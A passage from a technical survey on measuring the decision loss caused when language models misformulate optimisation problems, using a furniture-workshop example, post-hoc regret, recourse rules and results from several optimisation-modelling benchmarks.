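The reference model must include any recourse, such as overtime, that the evaluator allows for the generated plan. An extra hour of carpentry is worth 10 to the workshop, so if overtime costs 15 an hour, the best plan does not use it and 2,600 is the right standard. If overtime cost only 5 an hour, the generated plan would earn 2,650, and measuring it against 2,600 would give a loss of minus 50. But a workshop that can buy overtime after an error could also have bought it from the start. The best plan would then use 60 hours of overtime to make 80 tables and earn 2,900, so the real loss would be 250.

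A rule can also be too vague to determine a single loss. Suppose the rule is that the workshop works until the carpentry hours run out. If it makes the chairs first, it has 50 hours left for tables, finishes 25 and loses 100. If it makes the tables first, it finishes 30 tables and 40 chairs and loses 200.

### Post-hoc regret

Researchers on predict-then-optimise problems met the same difficulty when they began to forecast numbers in the constraints. Hu, Lee and Lee (2022), in *Predict+Optimize for Packing and Covering LPs with Unknown Parameters in Constraints*, proposed a measure called post-hoc regret. Their example is a merchant who orders stock before knowing how much warehouse space will be free. If the order is too large, a correction function changes it into one that fits, for instance by discarding some of each product. A penalty function then adds the cost of the change, such as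 the disposal fee. For a maximisation problem, with q′ as the corrected plan:

```
post-hoc regret  =  V(p) − V(q′)  +  penalty for changing q into q′
```

Post-hoc regret is never negative, because the corrected plan satisfies the real constraints and the penalty is at least zero. *Branch & Learn with Post-hoc Correction for Predict+Optimize* (2023) points out that post-hoc regret reduces to ordinary regret when only the objective is uncertain.

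For problems like the workshop's, in which every constraint is an upper limit on resources or sales, Hu and colleagues correct an infeasible plan by multiplying it by the largest fraction, up to one, that makes it feasible. The plan of 30 tables and 50 chairs needs 110 hours, so the fraction is 100/110. That leaves about 27 tables and 45 chairs, and a loss of 145 before any penalty. Their penalty is a chosen multiple of the value removed by scaling, and that value is 245 here. A multiple of 0.5 adds 123 and brings the total loss to 268.

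Cutting only the tables would have lost 100, so part of the 145 comes from the correction rule rather than the misreading. *Two-Stage Predict+Optimize for Mixed Integer Linear Programs with Unknown Parameters in Constraints* (Hu, Lee and Lee, 2023) removes this problem by replacing the correction function with a second optimisation. Once the true numbers are known, the solver finds the feasible plan with the highest value after subtracting the penalty for changing the first plan.

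Suppose the workshop pays 5 for each piece of furniture it adds to or removes from its schedule. Moving from 30 tables and 50 chairs to 20 tables and 60 chairs changes 20 pieces, so the loss is 100. If each change costs 10, the solver returns 25 tables and 50 chairs, and the loss is 150. For a given penalty, the second optimisation never gives a larger loss than a fixed correction, because the corrected plan is also available to the solver.

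The choice of rule had a large effect in Hu and colleagues' experiments. In one, a factory buys ore to make brass without knowing the ore's exact metal content. With the lowest penalty for late changes, one training method had an average post-hoc regret of 68.16 under the fixed correction and 45.27 under the second optimisation. When the penalty was 32 times as high, the figures were 206.84 and 200.42.

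The size of the penalty can also change which forecasting method looks best. For a titanium alloy, the same experiments compared five standard methods whose training ignored the penalty. A neural network came fourth at the lowest penalty and first at the highest. Its average regret rose from 6.56 to 32.16, while the regret of a method based on similar past cases rose from 6.13 to 41.49. The gap between these two methods is small compared with the variation between runs at the lowest penalty, but not at the highest.

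Later papers also use post-hoc regret. *Multi-Stage Predict+Optimize for (Mixed Integer) Linear Programs* extends the framework to numbers that become known in stages, and *PolyStepOR* (2026) uses the measure to test forecasts that affect the constraints.

### Which assumptions hold for language-model errors

The calculation carries over directly. An evaluator with a reference model, a plan and a recourse rule can correct the plan, add the penalty and compare the result with the best plan. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) treats the recourse rule as part of the problem specification, so the evaluator doesn't choose it after seeing the plan.

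The assumption that the truth comes out in time may not carry over to language-model errors. In Hu and colleagues' version of the stocking problem, the shop learns the exact space the night before the delivery and can still change the order for a surcharge. A language-model error has no set time when it is revealed. The workshop's owner knew all along that there were 100 carpentry hours, but may never check the code and find that the limit there is 110. The workshop will discover that error when the hours run out, but a missing safety rule might come to light only after an accident. Solving the corrected model again without penalty is therefore the best case.

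The second optimisation can change even a feasible plan, so it matters when the owner notices the error. If the language model misreads the table profit as 65, the plan of 50 tables loses 600. With a charge of 5 per change, the second optimisation would switch to 20 tables and 60 chairs, a change of 90 pieces, and the measured loss would be 450. That figure is right only if the owner notices the misread profit before production starts. The rule in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* leaves every feasible plan as it is, so it suits a silent failure better.

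Research on forecasts also usually assumes that only the numbers are uncertain. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2025) takes the number of constraints and the possible values of the variables as known, but a language model may get both wrong. If it uses one variable for a factory's total output, the plan doesn't specify what each production line should make, and the evaluator must fill in that detail before correcting the plan.

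A general correction can also fail when a constraint is missing. If the workshop had promised a customer 50 chairs, scaling the plan back to 45 would satisfy the carpentry limit but break the promise.

### Constraints that are too strict or reversed

If a spurious constraint is the model's only error, any plan the solver returns is still feasible, so the loss equals the value error. The earlier rule requiring at least 30 tables cost the workshop 200, while a rule requiring at least 20 would cost nothing. A rule requiring more than 50 tables would contradict the carpentry limit, so the solver would return no plan and the owner would notice.

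Language models can add constraints that belong to a familiar problem but are not in the description. In one problem from Wang, Song and colleagues, a buyer plans a trip to purchase goods and may skip cities. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required the buyer to visit every city, as in the better-known travelling salesman problem.

Some language models also added spurious constraints when the researchers asked for faster programs. The models added them to shorten the search, without proving that the best plan would satisfy them. In one production problem, such a constraint reduced GPT-5.3-Codex's accuracy from 100% to 43%.

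Constraints that are too strict appear to be rare in these tests. When the programs called a solver through Python, the checker labelled 837 wrong solutions infeasible and only 87 feasible but worse than the best. This comparison probably understates how common overly strict constraints are, because any solution that satisfies the constraints is correct for 58 of the 100 problems, so a program that is too strict still gets full marks if it finds one. Some of the 837 infeasible solutions also seem to involve overly strict constraints, including one from a route-planning program that ruled out moves that use no fuel.

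A language model can also reverse an inequality, for example by turning "at most" into "at least". *AlphaOPT* (2025), which describes a system that builds a library of modelling lessons, has a category for this error. Reversing a limit often has the same effect as leaving it out:

| Limit | Result if left out | Result if reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Carpentry, 100 hours | 80 tables (infeasible) | 80 tables (infeasible) |
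| Finishing, 80 hours | 15 tables, 70 chairs (infeasible) | 15 tables, 70 chairs (infeasible) |
| Sales, 70 chairs | 20 tables, 60 chairs (loss of 0) | 10 tables, 70 chairs (loss of 100) |

If the best plan without a limit exceeds that limit, it also satisfies the reversed limit, so the solver can return the same plan whether the limit is omitted or reversed. If the limit is slack, reversing it forces production up to the limit. In a linear program with one best plan, production then stops exactly at the limit, so the plan is feasible but worse.

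### Fractional plans and rounding

An optimisation model can have the right constraints but the wrong type of variable. Suppose a van can carry 1,000 kg. A pallet of tiles weighs 400 kg and earns 480, and a pallet of timber weighs 500 kg and earns 550. If the generated model allows fractional pallets, the solver returns a load of 2.5 pallets of tiles, worth 1,200.

Someone then has to round the plan, which is another recourse rule. Rounding up to three pallets of tiles overloads the van by 200 kg. Rounding down to two gives a plan worth 960. The best whole-number plan is two pallets of timber, worth 1,100, so rounding down loses 140, or 13%. Rounding the number of tile pallets can't produce the timber plan, because that plan contains no tiles.

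Such losses usually matter less when the quantities are large. Allowing fractions never lowers the reported value, so the loss from rounding down is at most the value of the fraction removed. Half a pallet of tiles is worth 240, a fifth of the van's reported profit. For a barge that carries 100,200 kg, the fractional plan is 250.5 pallets, worth 120,240, and the same half pallet is 0.2% of the total.

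Yes-or-no decisions do not benefit from size in this way. Suppose a firm needs to store 400 units. It can open a warehouse for 1,000 units at a fixed cost of 100,000, or rent space at 150 per unit. Renting is cheaper, at 60,000. If the generated model allows fractions, the solver opens 0.4 of the warehouse for 40,000. Rounding up costs the firm 100,000, a loss of 40,000 compared with renting. Rounding to the nearest whole number leaves the firm with no warehouse, and the loss is zero if it then rents the space.

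The opposite error is to require whole numbers unnecessarily, which works like a spurious constraint. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* gives the example of a diet problem in which a language model allowed only whole units of each food. The paper counts this as an error because the problem description did not ask for it. The resulting diet is still feasible but may cost more than necessary. The whole-unit model might still be preferable for someone who can buy food only in whole units.

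### Safety rules and other hard limits

Breaking the van's weight limit is harder to price than overtime. Carrying three pallets of tiles would break the limit and earn 1,440. If the fine for overloading were 300, the plan would still bring in 1,140, which is 40 more than the best legal plan. Subtracting the fine would therefore give a negative loss and rank the illegal plan first.

Post-hoc regret avoids this result because it counts the cost of the repair, not of the violation. The driver unloads one pallet, the remaining two earn 960, and the loss is 140 plus the cost of unloading. This works only if someone notices the overload before the van leaves. Otherwise the van drives overloaded, and some of the danger falls on other road users. Putting a sum on that danger requires a judgement about acceptable risk, which cannot be derived from the firm's accounts.

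One response is to keep the monetary measure but, as Hu and colleagues suggest, make the penalty infinite or very large where no correction is possible. They tested how the penalty used in training affected plans for packing items of uncertain size. None of the plans was feasible at the two lowest penalty factors, 0.05 and 0.25, but 51% were feasible at a factor of 1 and 99% at a factor of 4. A system trained with a low penalty can therefore learn to break limits and pay for the corrections. An infinite penalty would prevent that, but a single infeasible plan would then make the average loss infinite.

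Benchmarks can instead reject infeasible plans. *FrontierOR* (2026), which tests programs on large optimisation problems, gives an infeasible solution no credit for quality, however small the violation. This suits a safety rule, since a low cost does not make a dangerous plan acceptable. It is harsh for the workshop, where a plan that needs one extra hour of carpentry would score the same as one that needs sixty extra hours.

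Mandi, Berden and colleagues avoid corrections, partly because the right correction often differs from one problem to the next. They train forecasts with two penalties, one for forecasts that lead to infeasible plans and one for forecasts that rule out the best plan. The decision-maker chooses how to weight the penalties. This makes the preference explicit, but the decision-maker must still judge how much lost value to accept to avoid breaking constraints.

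The best argument for pricing violations is that firms already make such trade-offs when they pay for overtime or late changes to an order. Without a price, an evaluator cannot say whether a slightly infeasible plan is worse than a feasible but very wasteful one. But the price can decide the ranking, as it did for the titanium alloy, and a safety rule has no market price. Pricing is therefore reasonable where the firm can pay to fix the violation. Violations of safety rules need a separate count, because a single total would hide the judgement that people disagree about.

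## What have experiments measured so far?

Experiments on language models have mostly measured how far the reported value lies from the reference answer, not the decision loss. Two studies give enough detail to show what a decision loss would add. In *Peering Inside the Black Box* (October 2025), Refai and Ahmed score each part of a generated model separately and compare those scores with the value error. The RetailOpt-190 benchmark (February 2026) uses larger problems in which several constraints bind at once. Both studies score the solution by the reported value rather than the plan's true value.

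### Four problems and three language models

Refai and Ahmed tested GPT-5, LLaMA 3.1 (8B) and DeepSeek Math (7B) on four problems from the ComplexOR benchmark. The easy problem is to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. The two medium ones are to assign aircraft to routes and to find the cheapest diet that meets nutritional needs, and the hard one is to schedule aircraft landings. Each language model attempted every problem with six prompts, for 72 outputs in total. The prompts range from a plain instruction to "self-consistency", where the language model writes three formulations and picks one, and "modular" prompting, where it writes the variables, objective and constraints in separate steps.

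They score the constraints in two ways:

```
constraint precision = correct constraints generated / all constraints generated
constraint recall    = correct constraints generated / all constraints in the reference
```

The workshop's generated model has a constraint recall of 2/3 whether it leaves out the limit on chairs or the carpentry limit. Leaving out the limit on chairs causes no decision loss, but without the carpentry limit, the solver returns a plan for 80 tables that the workshop has no time to make.

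Two other scores are root mean squared errors (RMSE). An RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between the generated and reference values across several inputs. Constraint RMSE compares every constraint that appears in both models, at 100 random settings of the variables. Objective RMSE compares the objectives. The paper describes objective RMSE as a comparison across sampled inputs, but its formula compares optimal values. The printed results fit the description better, because one LLaMA output has an objective RMSE of 252 and a gap of zero.

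An objective RMSE also says little about the cost of an error. With the workshop's five corner plans as the sampled inputs, three misreadings of the profits give:

| Misreading | Objective RMSE | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Table profit read as 50 | 245 | 0 |
| Table profit read as 65 | 612 | 600 |
| Both profits read as double | 2,070 | 0 |

The largest RMSE belongs to a harmless error, because doubling every profit leaves the ranking of the plans unchanged.

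Constraint RMSE has a similar weakness. Suppose one generated model sets the limit at 80 chairs instead of 70, and another sets the available carpentry time at 110 hours instead of 100. Each is off by ten at every input, so the two models get the same score. The first still leads to the best plan, but the second leads to a plan that needs ten more hours than the workshop has. A model that correctly expresses the carpentry limit in minutes would score much worse than either, although it allows exactly the right plans.

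### Two of the problems worked by hand

Refai and Ahmed give an example in which a language model recovered only two of the four constraints in the aircraft assignment problem, yet the optimality gap was zero. The generated model limited the number of aircraft and required the demand on each route to be met. It lacked a capacity constraint and the rule that every variable must be 0 or 1. Refai and Ahmed use the example to argue that a matching objective value can hide a flawed formulation. Their sample data can also be used to examine whether the resulting plan would be bad.

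The airline has two aircraft of type 1, three of type 2 and one of type 3. It must carry 100 passengers on route 1 and 150 on route 2. The reference model allows at most one aircraft of each type on each route, and its lowest cost is 700. Two plans have that cost:

| Plan | Cost | Does the reference model allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft of type 1 and one of type 2 on each route | 250 + 450 = 700 | yes |
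| Two of type 1 on route 1, two of type 2 on route 2 | 200 + 500 = 700 | no |

Without the 0-or-1 rule, a solver that works with whole aircraft could return either plan, and the gap would be zero in both cases. An evaluator who checked the plans against the reference model would accept one and reject the other. The rejection might be unfair, because the printed description only requires that the airline use no more aircraft of each type than it has. It doesn't forbid sending two of the same type on one route. On that reading, both plans are acceptable and the reference model is too strict.

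If the generated model also allowed fractions, the solver could send 1.875 aircraft of type 2 on route 2 and reduce the cost to 668.75. That is 4.5% below the reference value, which would explain the gap of 0.04 in two of LLaMA's outputs. Rounding up to two aircraft brings the cost back to 700. The value error of 4.5% would then cause no loss, provided the airline may use two aircraft of one type on a route.

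In the landing problem, three aircraft have target times of 4, 8 and 14, and each unit of time by which an aircraft lands early or late adds a penalty. No pair needs a separation of more than 4, so all three can land on time without penalty. The separation rules, which make this problem hard to formulate, therefore don't affect the best schedule. GPT-5 enforced them only partly under four of the six prompts, but an optimisation model with the right penalties and time windows returns the best schedule even if it ignores separation completely. That model would fail if two aircraft had the same target time.

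The formula for the gap divides by the optimal value, so the gap is also undefined when the optimal value is zero. The paper still reports gaps between 0.24 and 1.00 for most of LLaMA's and DeepSeek's landing schedules, but the stated formula cannot have produced these values.

### Does constraint recall matter most?

Refai and Ahmed conclude that the solver's result depends mainly on high constraint recall and low constraint RMSE, and that constraint precision and the scores for decision variables are secondary. Their tables give a gap for 69 of the 72 outputs, which divide as follows:

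| | Gap of zero | Gap above zero |
|---|---|---|
| All reference constraints recovered | 41 | 7 |
| At least one missing | 12 | 9 |

A missing constraint makes a nonzero gap more likely, but more than half of the outputs that were missing a constraint still had a gap of zero. Seven of the nine outputs in the bottom right cell are for the landing problem, where the formula doesn't work.

The pattern may also partly reflect which language model wrote each output. All 24 of GPT-5's outputs had a gap of zero, including five that missed constraints. The two smaller systems made more errors of every kind, so weaker modelling in general could explain both their missing constraints and their gaps.

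Constraint RMSE correlates more strongly with the gap, at 0.92, but this depends almost entirely on one output, and without it the correlation falls to about 0.18. Given the self-consistency prompt for the aircraft problem, LLaMA wrote a model with a constraint RMSE of 37.63 and a gap of 160. Its reported cost was wrong by 112,000 when the right answer was 700. No other gap in the tables is above 1. A planner would have noticed an error of 112,000 immediately, so it is the least likely of the errors to lead to a bad decision.

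The diet problem shows that an incomplete list of constraints can be harmless. Six of the 18 outputs for this problem missed at least one constraint, but all 18 had a gap of zero. DeepSeek often left out the rule that amounts of food cannot be negative. Gurobi, the solver in this study, applies that rule by default, which may be why leaving it out had no effect.

Four problems are too few to establish which score matters most, and six prompts for the same problem are not six independent tests. The study does support the narrower claim that comparing constraints one by one reveals flaws that do not show up in the reported value. Whether those flaws worsen the decision depends on which constraints bind, but constraint recall gives every constraint the same weight.

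### 190 retail problems

In the landing problem, the constraints that were difficult for language models had no effect on the answer. In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) built RetailOpt-190 so that constraints would interact. In the base case, a retailer supplies three products to five distribution centres over 20 periods. Demand for the basic product peaks at 1,300 units per period, but at most 800 can arrive, so the retailer has to build up stock beforehand. It cannot start too early, because the products expire after 10, 8 and 4 periods, and cold storage limits how much it can hold. A premium product can replace the basic one, but each unit takes up three times the space.

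Lian and colleagues then varied this case in 38 ways. One variation cuts storage to 30%, another stops deliveries around the peak, and another sets a minimum order of 300 units. Some combine several difficulties. Each variation has five versions, which makes up the 190 problems. Four of the five versions change demand and storage by up to 15%. A program counts as correct if its reported value is close enough to the value from the researchers' handwritten formulation.

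The table shows the results when the language model wrote the program directly, with the number of programs in brackets:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program runs and returns a plan | 72.1% (137) | 91.1% (173) |
| Reported value within 1% | 26.8% (51) | 3.7% (7) |
| Reported value within 0.01% | 22.6% (43) | 0.5% (1) |

DeepSeek wrote more programs that ran, but only one of its 173 plans had the right value. Three smaller language models, including two trained for optimisation modelling, got none right. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to write out the mathematics before the code, the share of programs that were correct rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. The share that ran fell from 91.1% to 53.2%, so counting only the programs that ran would have made the change look like a large decline in performance.

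Relaxing the tolerance from 0.01% to 1% makes only eight more of Claude's programs and six more of DeepSeek's count as correct. Most of the wrong values are therefore off by more than 1%, as they were in 86 of Claude's 137 plans and 166 of DeepSeek's 173. Lian and colleagues think the near misses come from models with the right structure and slightly wrong coefficients. That is plausible, but a missing constraint can also produce a near miss. When a chair earns 41, leaving out the workshop's limit on chairs changes the reported value by only 0.3% but causes a loss of 12%.

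The percentages are less precise than they look because the five versions of a variation share the same structure, so a language model that gets one wrong is likely to get all five wrong. The paper also gives the tolerance for the 20 problems with minimum orders, pack sizes and similar rules as 1% in some places and 10% in another.

Some failures may come from the benchmark itself. Lian and colleagues' example prompt divides each product's deliveries among the centres in proportion to demand, but their printed reference formulation allows a separate order for each centre. Where storage is tight, the two can have different optimal values. If the reference answers come from the printed formulation, a program that followed the prompt could be marked wrong. This probably explains only some of the failures, because all five language models also scored zero on a variation with scarce supply and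 almost unlimited storage.

### What the wrong values would cost the retailer

An example using the benchmark's prices shows how much the value error and the decision loss can differ. Lian and colleagues warn that a model must set the initial stock of older goods to zero, because otherwise the solver can sell goods that do not exist. Suppose a customer wants one unit of the basic product, which costs 10 to buy, and a lost sale costs the retailer 50. The right plan is to buy the unit for 10. If the model omits the zero-stock condition, the solver meets the demand from stock that does not exist, so the plan orders nothing and has a reported cost of zero. The value error is 10, the gap between the reported cost and the correct one, but the retailer loses the sale and bears a cost of 50 instead of 10, so the decision loss is 40.

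Another frequent mistake, by contrast, probably causes almost no decision loss. Language models charge for storing goods that expire in the same period, although the optimisation model already charges for their disposal. A basic unit that expires should cost 12 (10 for purchase and 2 for disposal), but the mistake raises this to 13. A lost sale costs 50, so the extra 1 would rarely change an order. The program still fails at both tolerances if enough goods expire.

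Lian and colleagues also published the sizes of the value errors on IndustryOR. Among the programs that ran, 34% reported a value within 1% of the reference, 19% were off by between 1% and 10%, and 47% were off by more than 10%. They attribute the small deviations to subtle errors in coefficients and the large ones to basic misunderstandings of the problem. They say this is why their repair method, which changes the data and checks whether the solver's answer changes in response, finds few errors on IndustryOR that it can both detect and correct.

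The paper does not name the language model behind these figures or state whether they include correct programs. The figures probably exclude correct programs. A correct program has a deviation of almost zero, so if the 34% included correct programs, the language model's accuracy could be at most 34%. Only one of the five systems, OptMATH-32B, scored that low on IndustryOR. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 66% and 68%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 between 50% and 62%.

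These deviations are value errors, because they are calculated without using the plan. If a language model misread the workshop's table profit as 55, the solver would report 2,900. This 11.5% deviation would put the program in the worst group, even though its plan would still be the best one.

If a program has the right objective and its plan is feasible, a deviation under 1% would also mean a loss under 1%. However, the published distribution does not separate these programs from the rest.

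### Studies that report regret or gains

In their overview of evaluation methods, Refai and Ahmed cite 26 works for solution accuracy, seven for the optimality gap and only one for "relative regret", which they define as the loss in performance compared with the optimal solution. They cite two for "utility improvement", a gain over some baseline in natural units such as dollars or minutes. One of these is also the work cited for relative regret, so they cite only two different works for the two measures combined.

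*Generative AI Agents with Large Language Model for Satellite Networks* (2024) describes a language-model agent that helps an engineer formulate a satellite communication problem. The agent looks up expert knowledge on four aspects of the model (the network scenario, the access protocol, the channel model and the goal) and writes the formulation step by step. In the main example, the satellite must divide its limited transmission power to maximise the users' total data rate while giving every user a minimum rate.

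These problems are too hard to solve exactly at a realistic size, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning searches for a good plan. That adds a second source of loss. Even with a perfect model of the workshop, an approximate method might return 10 tables and 70 chairs, which would lose the workshop 100. The satellite policy learns from the formulation that the agent helped to write. If the "optimal solution" is the optimum of that formulation, the regret measures how well the policy solves it and excludes the loss from any modelling error. The paper does warn about such errors, noting that an engineer who assumes a stable channel for a fast-moving satellite could make communication much less efficient.

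The other source for utility improvement is *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had language models schedule meetings, trade fruit and debate with each other. A solver treated each conversation as a game and recommended a move, such as which day to propose or what tone to use. The researchers measured how much a player gained by following the advice when the opponent did not. Across 200 games, the average gain was 0.106 in the debates, where a player scores either 0 or 1, and just under 0.04 in the other two settings.

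These gains measure how much a solver's advice helps in conversation, not the losses caused by wrongly formulated models. Another language model assigned the payoffs. Gemp and colleagues checked its judgement against known payoffs in meetings and trades and found errors that were often below 10%. Even so, a gain in those payoffs is more like the workshop's reported value than its actual takings.

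A broader review also emphasises reported values. In *Teaching LLMs to Think Mathematically*, Abdel-Rahman, Alslman and colleagues (2025) examined 51 papers and ran their own tests on computer-network problems, using the measures they considered most widely accepted. These were the optimality gap, the share of programs that compile and a score for how closely the generated text matches the reference text. Refai is an author of both overviews, so they are not independent evidence about the field.

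*OR-License*, the benchmark of paid consulting projects, is still the clearest example of researchers recalculating the value of submitted plans. But its score covers everything the system did, from questioning the client to delivering the plan, so it does not isolate the loss caused by a wrong formulation. None of these experiments measured the average size of that loss.

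## How can a benchmark report decision loss?

A benchmark can report decision loss if it stores the plan from each generated model and evaluates that plan with the reference model. Benchmarks built for other purposes already contain most of the necessary parts.

### The measurement, step by step

For each problem description, the evaluator needs a reference model, some data and a recourse rule. The measurement then has seven steps:

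1. Solve the generated model and store the plan as well as the reported value.
2. Translate the plan into the reference model's variables.
3. Check the plan against every constraint in the reference model, including whole-number requirements.
4. If the plan breaks a constraint, apply the recourse rule.
5. Calculate the plan's true value with the reference objective and subtract it from the best achievable value.
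6. Divide the loss by a scale that makes different problems comparable.
7. Repeat with other data for the same description.

Suppose a language model reads the workshop's 80 finishing hours as 90. The solver returns 15 tables and 70 chairs and reports 2,700. The plan needs 85 finishing hours, five more than the workshop has. If the rule is to cut tables until the plan fits, the workshop makes 10 tables and 70 chairs and earns 2,500. The loss is 100, or 3.8% of the optimum.

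Translating the plan can be difficult, because the generated model may have a variable for each delivery route while the reference model has one for each road. *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) reduces this problem by fixing the output format. The task specifies the quantities the program must print, but the language model can choose its own variables inside the program. The benchmark also evaluates the printed solution itself, because a problem may have several best plans and a comparison with one stored plan would reject the others.

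### Checking the plan

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) already checks plans and recalculates their value on 200 problems from ten areas, such as shift scheduling and vehicle routing. A language model reads each problem and must produce the plan itself, without a solver. A program then tests every constraint, recalculates the objective from the quantities in the plan and compares it with an optimum that Gurobi has proved. For a feasible plan, the gap is the decision loss divided by the optimum.

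These are the results for six language models, which newer ones have since replaced:

| Language model | Feasible plans | Average quality of feasible plans (optimum = 100%) | Feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 95.2% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 93.8% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 96.0% | 21.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 94.0% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 89.0% | 8.5% |
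| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 94.8% | 8.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest decision loss on its feasible plans. But if infeasible plans count as worthless, its plans average about 47% of the optimum, compared with 62% for GPT-5.2-pro.

The last column depends heavily on the 0.1% threshold. In facility location, where a firm decides which sites to open, none of the 102 feasible plans came within 0.1% of the optimum, but 27% came within 5%. The median gap of 9.4% is more informative than either share.

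Each language model also gave a value for its plan, and this value was wrong on 20 to 34 of the 200 problems. GPT-5.2-pro once produced a correct assignment but gave a value 2.3 times the true one. An evaluator therefore has to recalculate the value of each plan.

*ConstraintBench* does not test whether a language model can write an optimisation model, though its checking program could also check plans from a solver. It has no recourse rule, so a plan that breaks one constraint gets the same score as a plan that breaks them all.

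Tso and colleagues say that using Gurobi eliminates the faulty answers found in older benchmarks. But Gurobi's proof does not show that the formal model matches the text, which a language-model agent wrote. In project planning, all six language models gave tasks too little time on nearly every problem. Tso and colleagues attribute this to misreading, but unclear wording could also explain it.

### Partial credit for the reported value

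Most benchmarks that test formulation give only a pass or fail, but in *NLData2Opt*, Liu and colleagues give partial credit. The score is one minus the relative value error, with a minimum of zero, and a program that fails to run scores zero.

Liu and colleagues took problems from MAMO and an older collection, NLP4LP, and made nine versions of each. One version has all the numbers in the text. The others put the numbers in tables, and some also require a calculation or a forecast, or add irrelevant columns. On a sample of about 30 complex MAMO problems, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.74 with the numbers in the text, 0.85 with the numbers in tables and 0.61 when it had to calculate some of them.

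An average of 0.6 is hard to interpret, because it could mean that 40% of the programs crashed and the rest were perfect, or that every program ran and was off by 40%. Liu and colleagues therefore also report how many programs ran. When the numbers were in the text, 51% of the programs ran and 23% gave exactly the right value, compared with 42% and 8% when the task required a calculation.

Because the score uses only the reported value, it has the same weakness as answer accuracy. In the workshop example, an answer based on a table profit of 50 scores 0.92 and costs nothing, while one based on profits of 52 and 20 scores 1.00 and costs 600. *NLData2Opt* does not test whether the plan is feasible or what it would earn, but it has a formal reference model for every task, so an evaluator could add these checks. It also keeps the formulation and the data in separate files, so it is easy to run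 one generated model on several data sets.

### Choosing the data sets

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, argue that a word problem describes a whole family of problems with the same structure and different numbers. If unsold chairs are worth nothing, leaving out the limit on chairs costs the workshop 400 when it can sell 40 chairs, 200 when it can sell 50, and nothing when it can sell 60, 70 or 80. The average loss over these five cases is 120.

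*An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a wrong constraint is harmless under one profit function but harmful under another. Benchmarks rarely test for this. Only 23 of the 164 problems in *DCP-Bench-Open* have more than one data set, and Michailidis and colleagues report significantly lower accuracy on the strictest measure that uses them.

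Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SAA*, vary the data to rule out lucky guesses. In their study the language model supplies data instead of a formulation. For example, it answers questions as a simulated customer, and a program finds the best decision for those answers. They score the decision by its competitive ratio:

```
competitive ratio = true value of the decision / true value of the best decision
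```

For a problem about costs they turn the fraction over, so the ratio is never above 1. For a problem about profits, one minus the ratio is the decision loss as a share of the optimum. They study three decisions:

- In the assortment problem, a seller chooses which of ten kinds of sushi to offer. The real preferences are the rankings of 600 survey respondents in Japan, and the sizes of the items and the space available vary.
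- In the pricing problem, a seller sets the price of a cocoa product in the Philippines. The real data are 100 people's bids for each of six products, and the unit cost varies.
- In the newsvendor problem, a shop decides how many trousers to stock each week. The real data are 30 weeks of sales for 300 H&M products, and the relative cost of having too few or too many varies.

For each decision they calculate an average ratio over a range of these varying numbers. They also search for the numbers that give the lowest ratio. These are some of the pricing results, where a lower distance means that the data resemble the real bids more closely:

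| Source of customer data | Distance from real bids | Lowest ratio, costs up to 32 | Average ratio, costs up to 32 | Average ratio, costs up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bids | 20.89 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o as simulated customers | 15.66 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 5 real customers | 11.93 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 20 real customers | 6.15 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

GPT-4o's simulated bids resembled the real bids less than a sample of five real customers' bids did, but they led to better prices when costs were low. People tend to bid round numbers, and so did GPT-4o. The best price is often a round number too, because demand drops just above it.

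The result changes when costs can go up to 100. GPT-4o's data then do worse than data from five real customers and slightly worse than random bids. Baek and colleagues explain that at high costs only a very precise price earns anything. The best method can therefore depend on the range of the data, so benchmark designers should fix the range before testing, ideally using values that users meet in practice.

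In the assortment problem, GPT-4o's simulated customers had an average ratio of 0.96 when the seller could offer two items of equal size, but the lowest ratio across all sizes and budgets was 0.44. In the newsvendor problem, the language models' forecasts did about as well on average as the pooled sales of all 300 products, but much better in the worst case.

Baek and colleagues give the optimiser the right objective and constraints throughout. Their study therefore does not test formulation errors, and it needs no recourse rule because every decision is feasible.

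### Tracing the loss to one error

An evaluator can compare types of error by starting with a correct model, changing one element and measuring the loss. Any loss must come from that change. Two groups already make such changes for other reasons. One example is *OptArgus*, for which experts planted exactly one error at a time in 484 checked reference models to test a detector.

Zhou and colleagues automate the changes to produce training examples for their judging model. Their program may relax a variable's type, reverse the objective, drop a term, shift a limit, swap two variables or delete a constraint. It then discards any result that crashes or has no feasible plan, which leaves only silent failures. Neither group calculated the decision loss that the errors would cause.

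Suppose the rule in the workshop example is again to cut tables until the plan fits. The decision loss is then 600 for deleting the carpentry limit, 100 for deleting the finishing limit and zero for deleting the limit on chairs. The average loss for a deleted constraint is 233, compared with 2,600 for a reversed objective.

These averages still need weighting by how often each error occurs. The planted errors in *OptArgus* include 271 in objectives and 257 in constraints, but in real outputs constraint errors were about six times as common as objective errors. An unweighted average would therefore give objective errors far too much influence.

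Changing one element at a time also misses errors that cause a loss only in combination. For example, the misread profits of 55 and 25 cause a loss of 600 together, but neither causes a loss alone. An evaluator could look for such cases by correcting the errors in a real output one by one. Here, correcting either profit removes the whole loss, so there is no unique way to divide the 600 between the two errors.

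### Ties and scales

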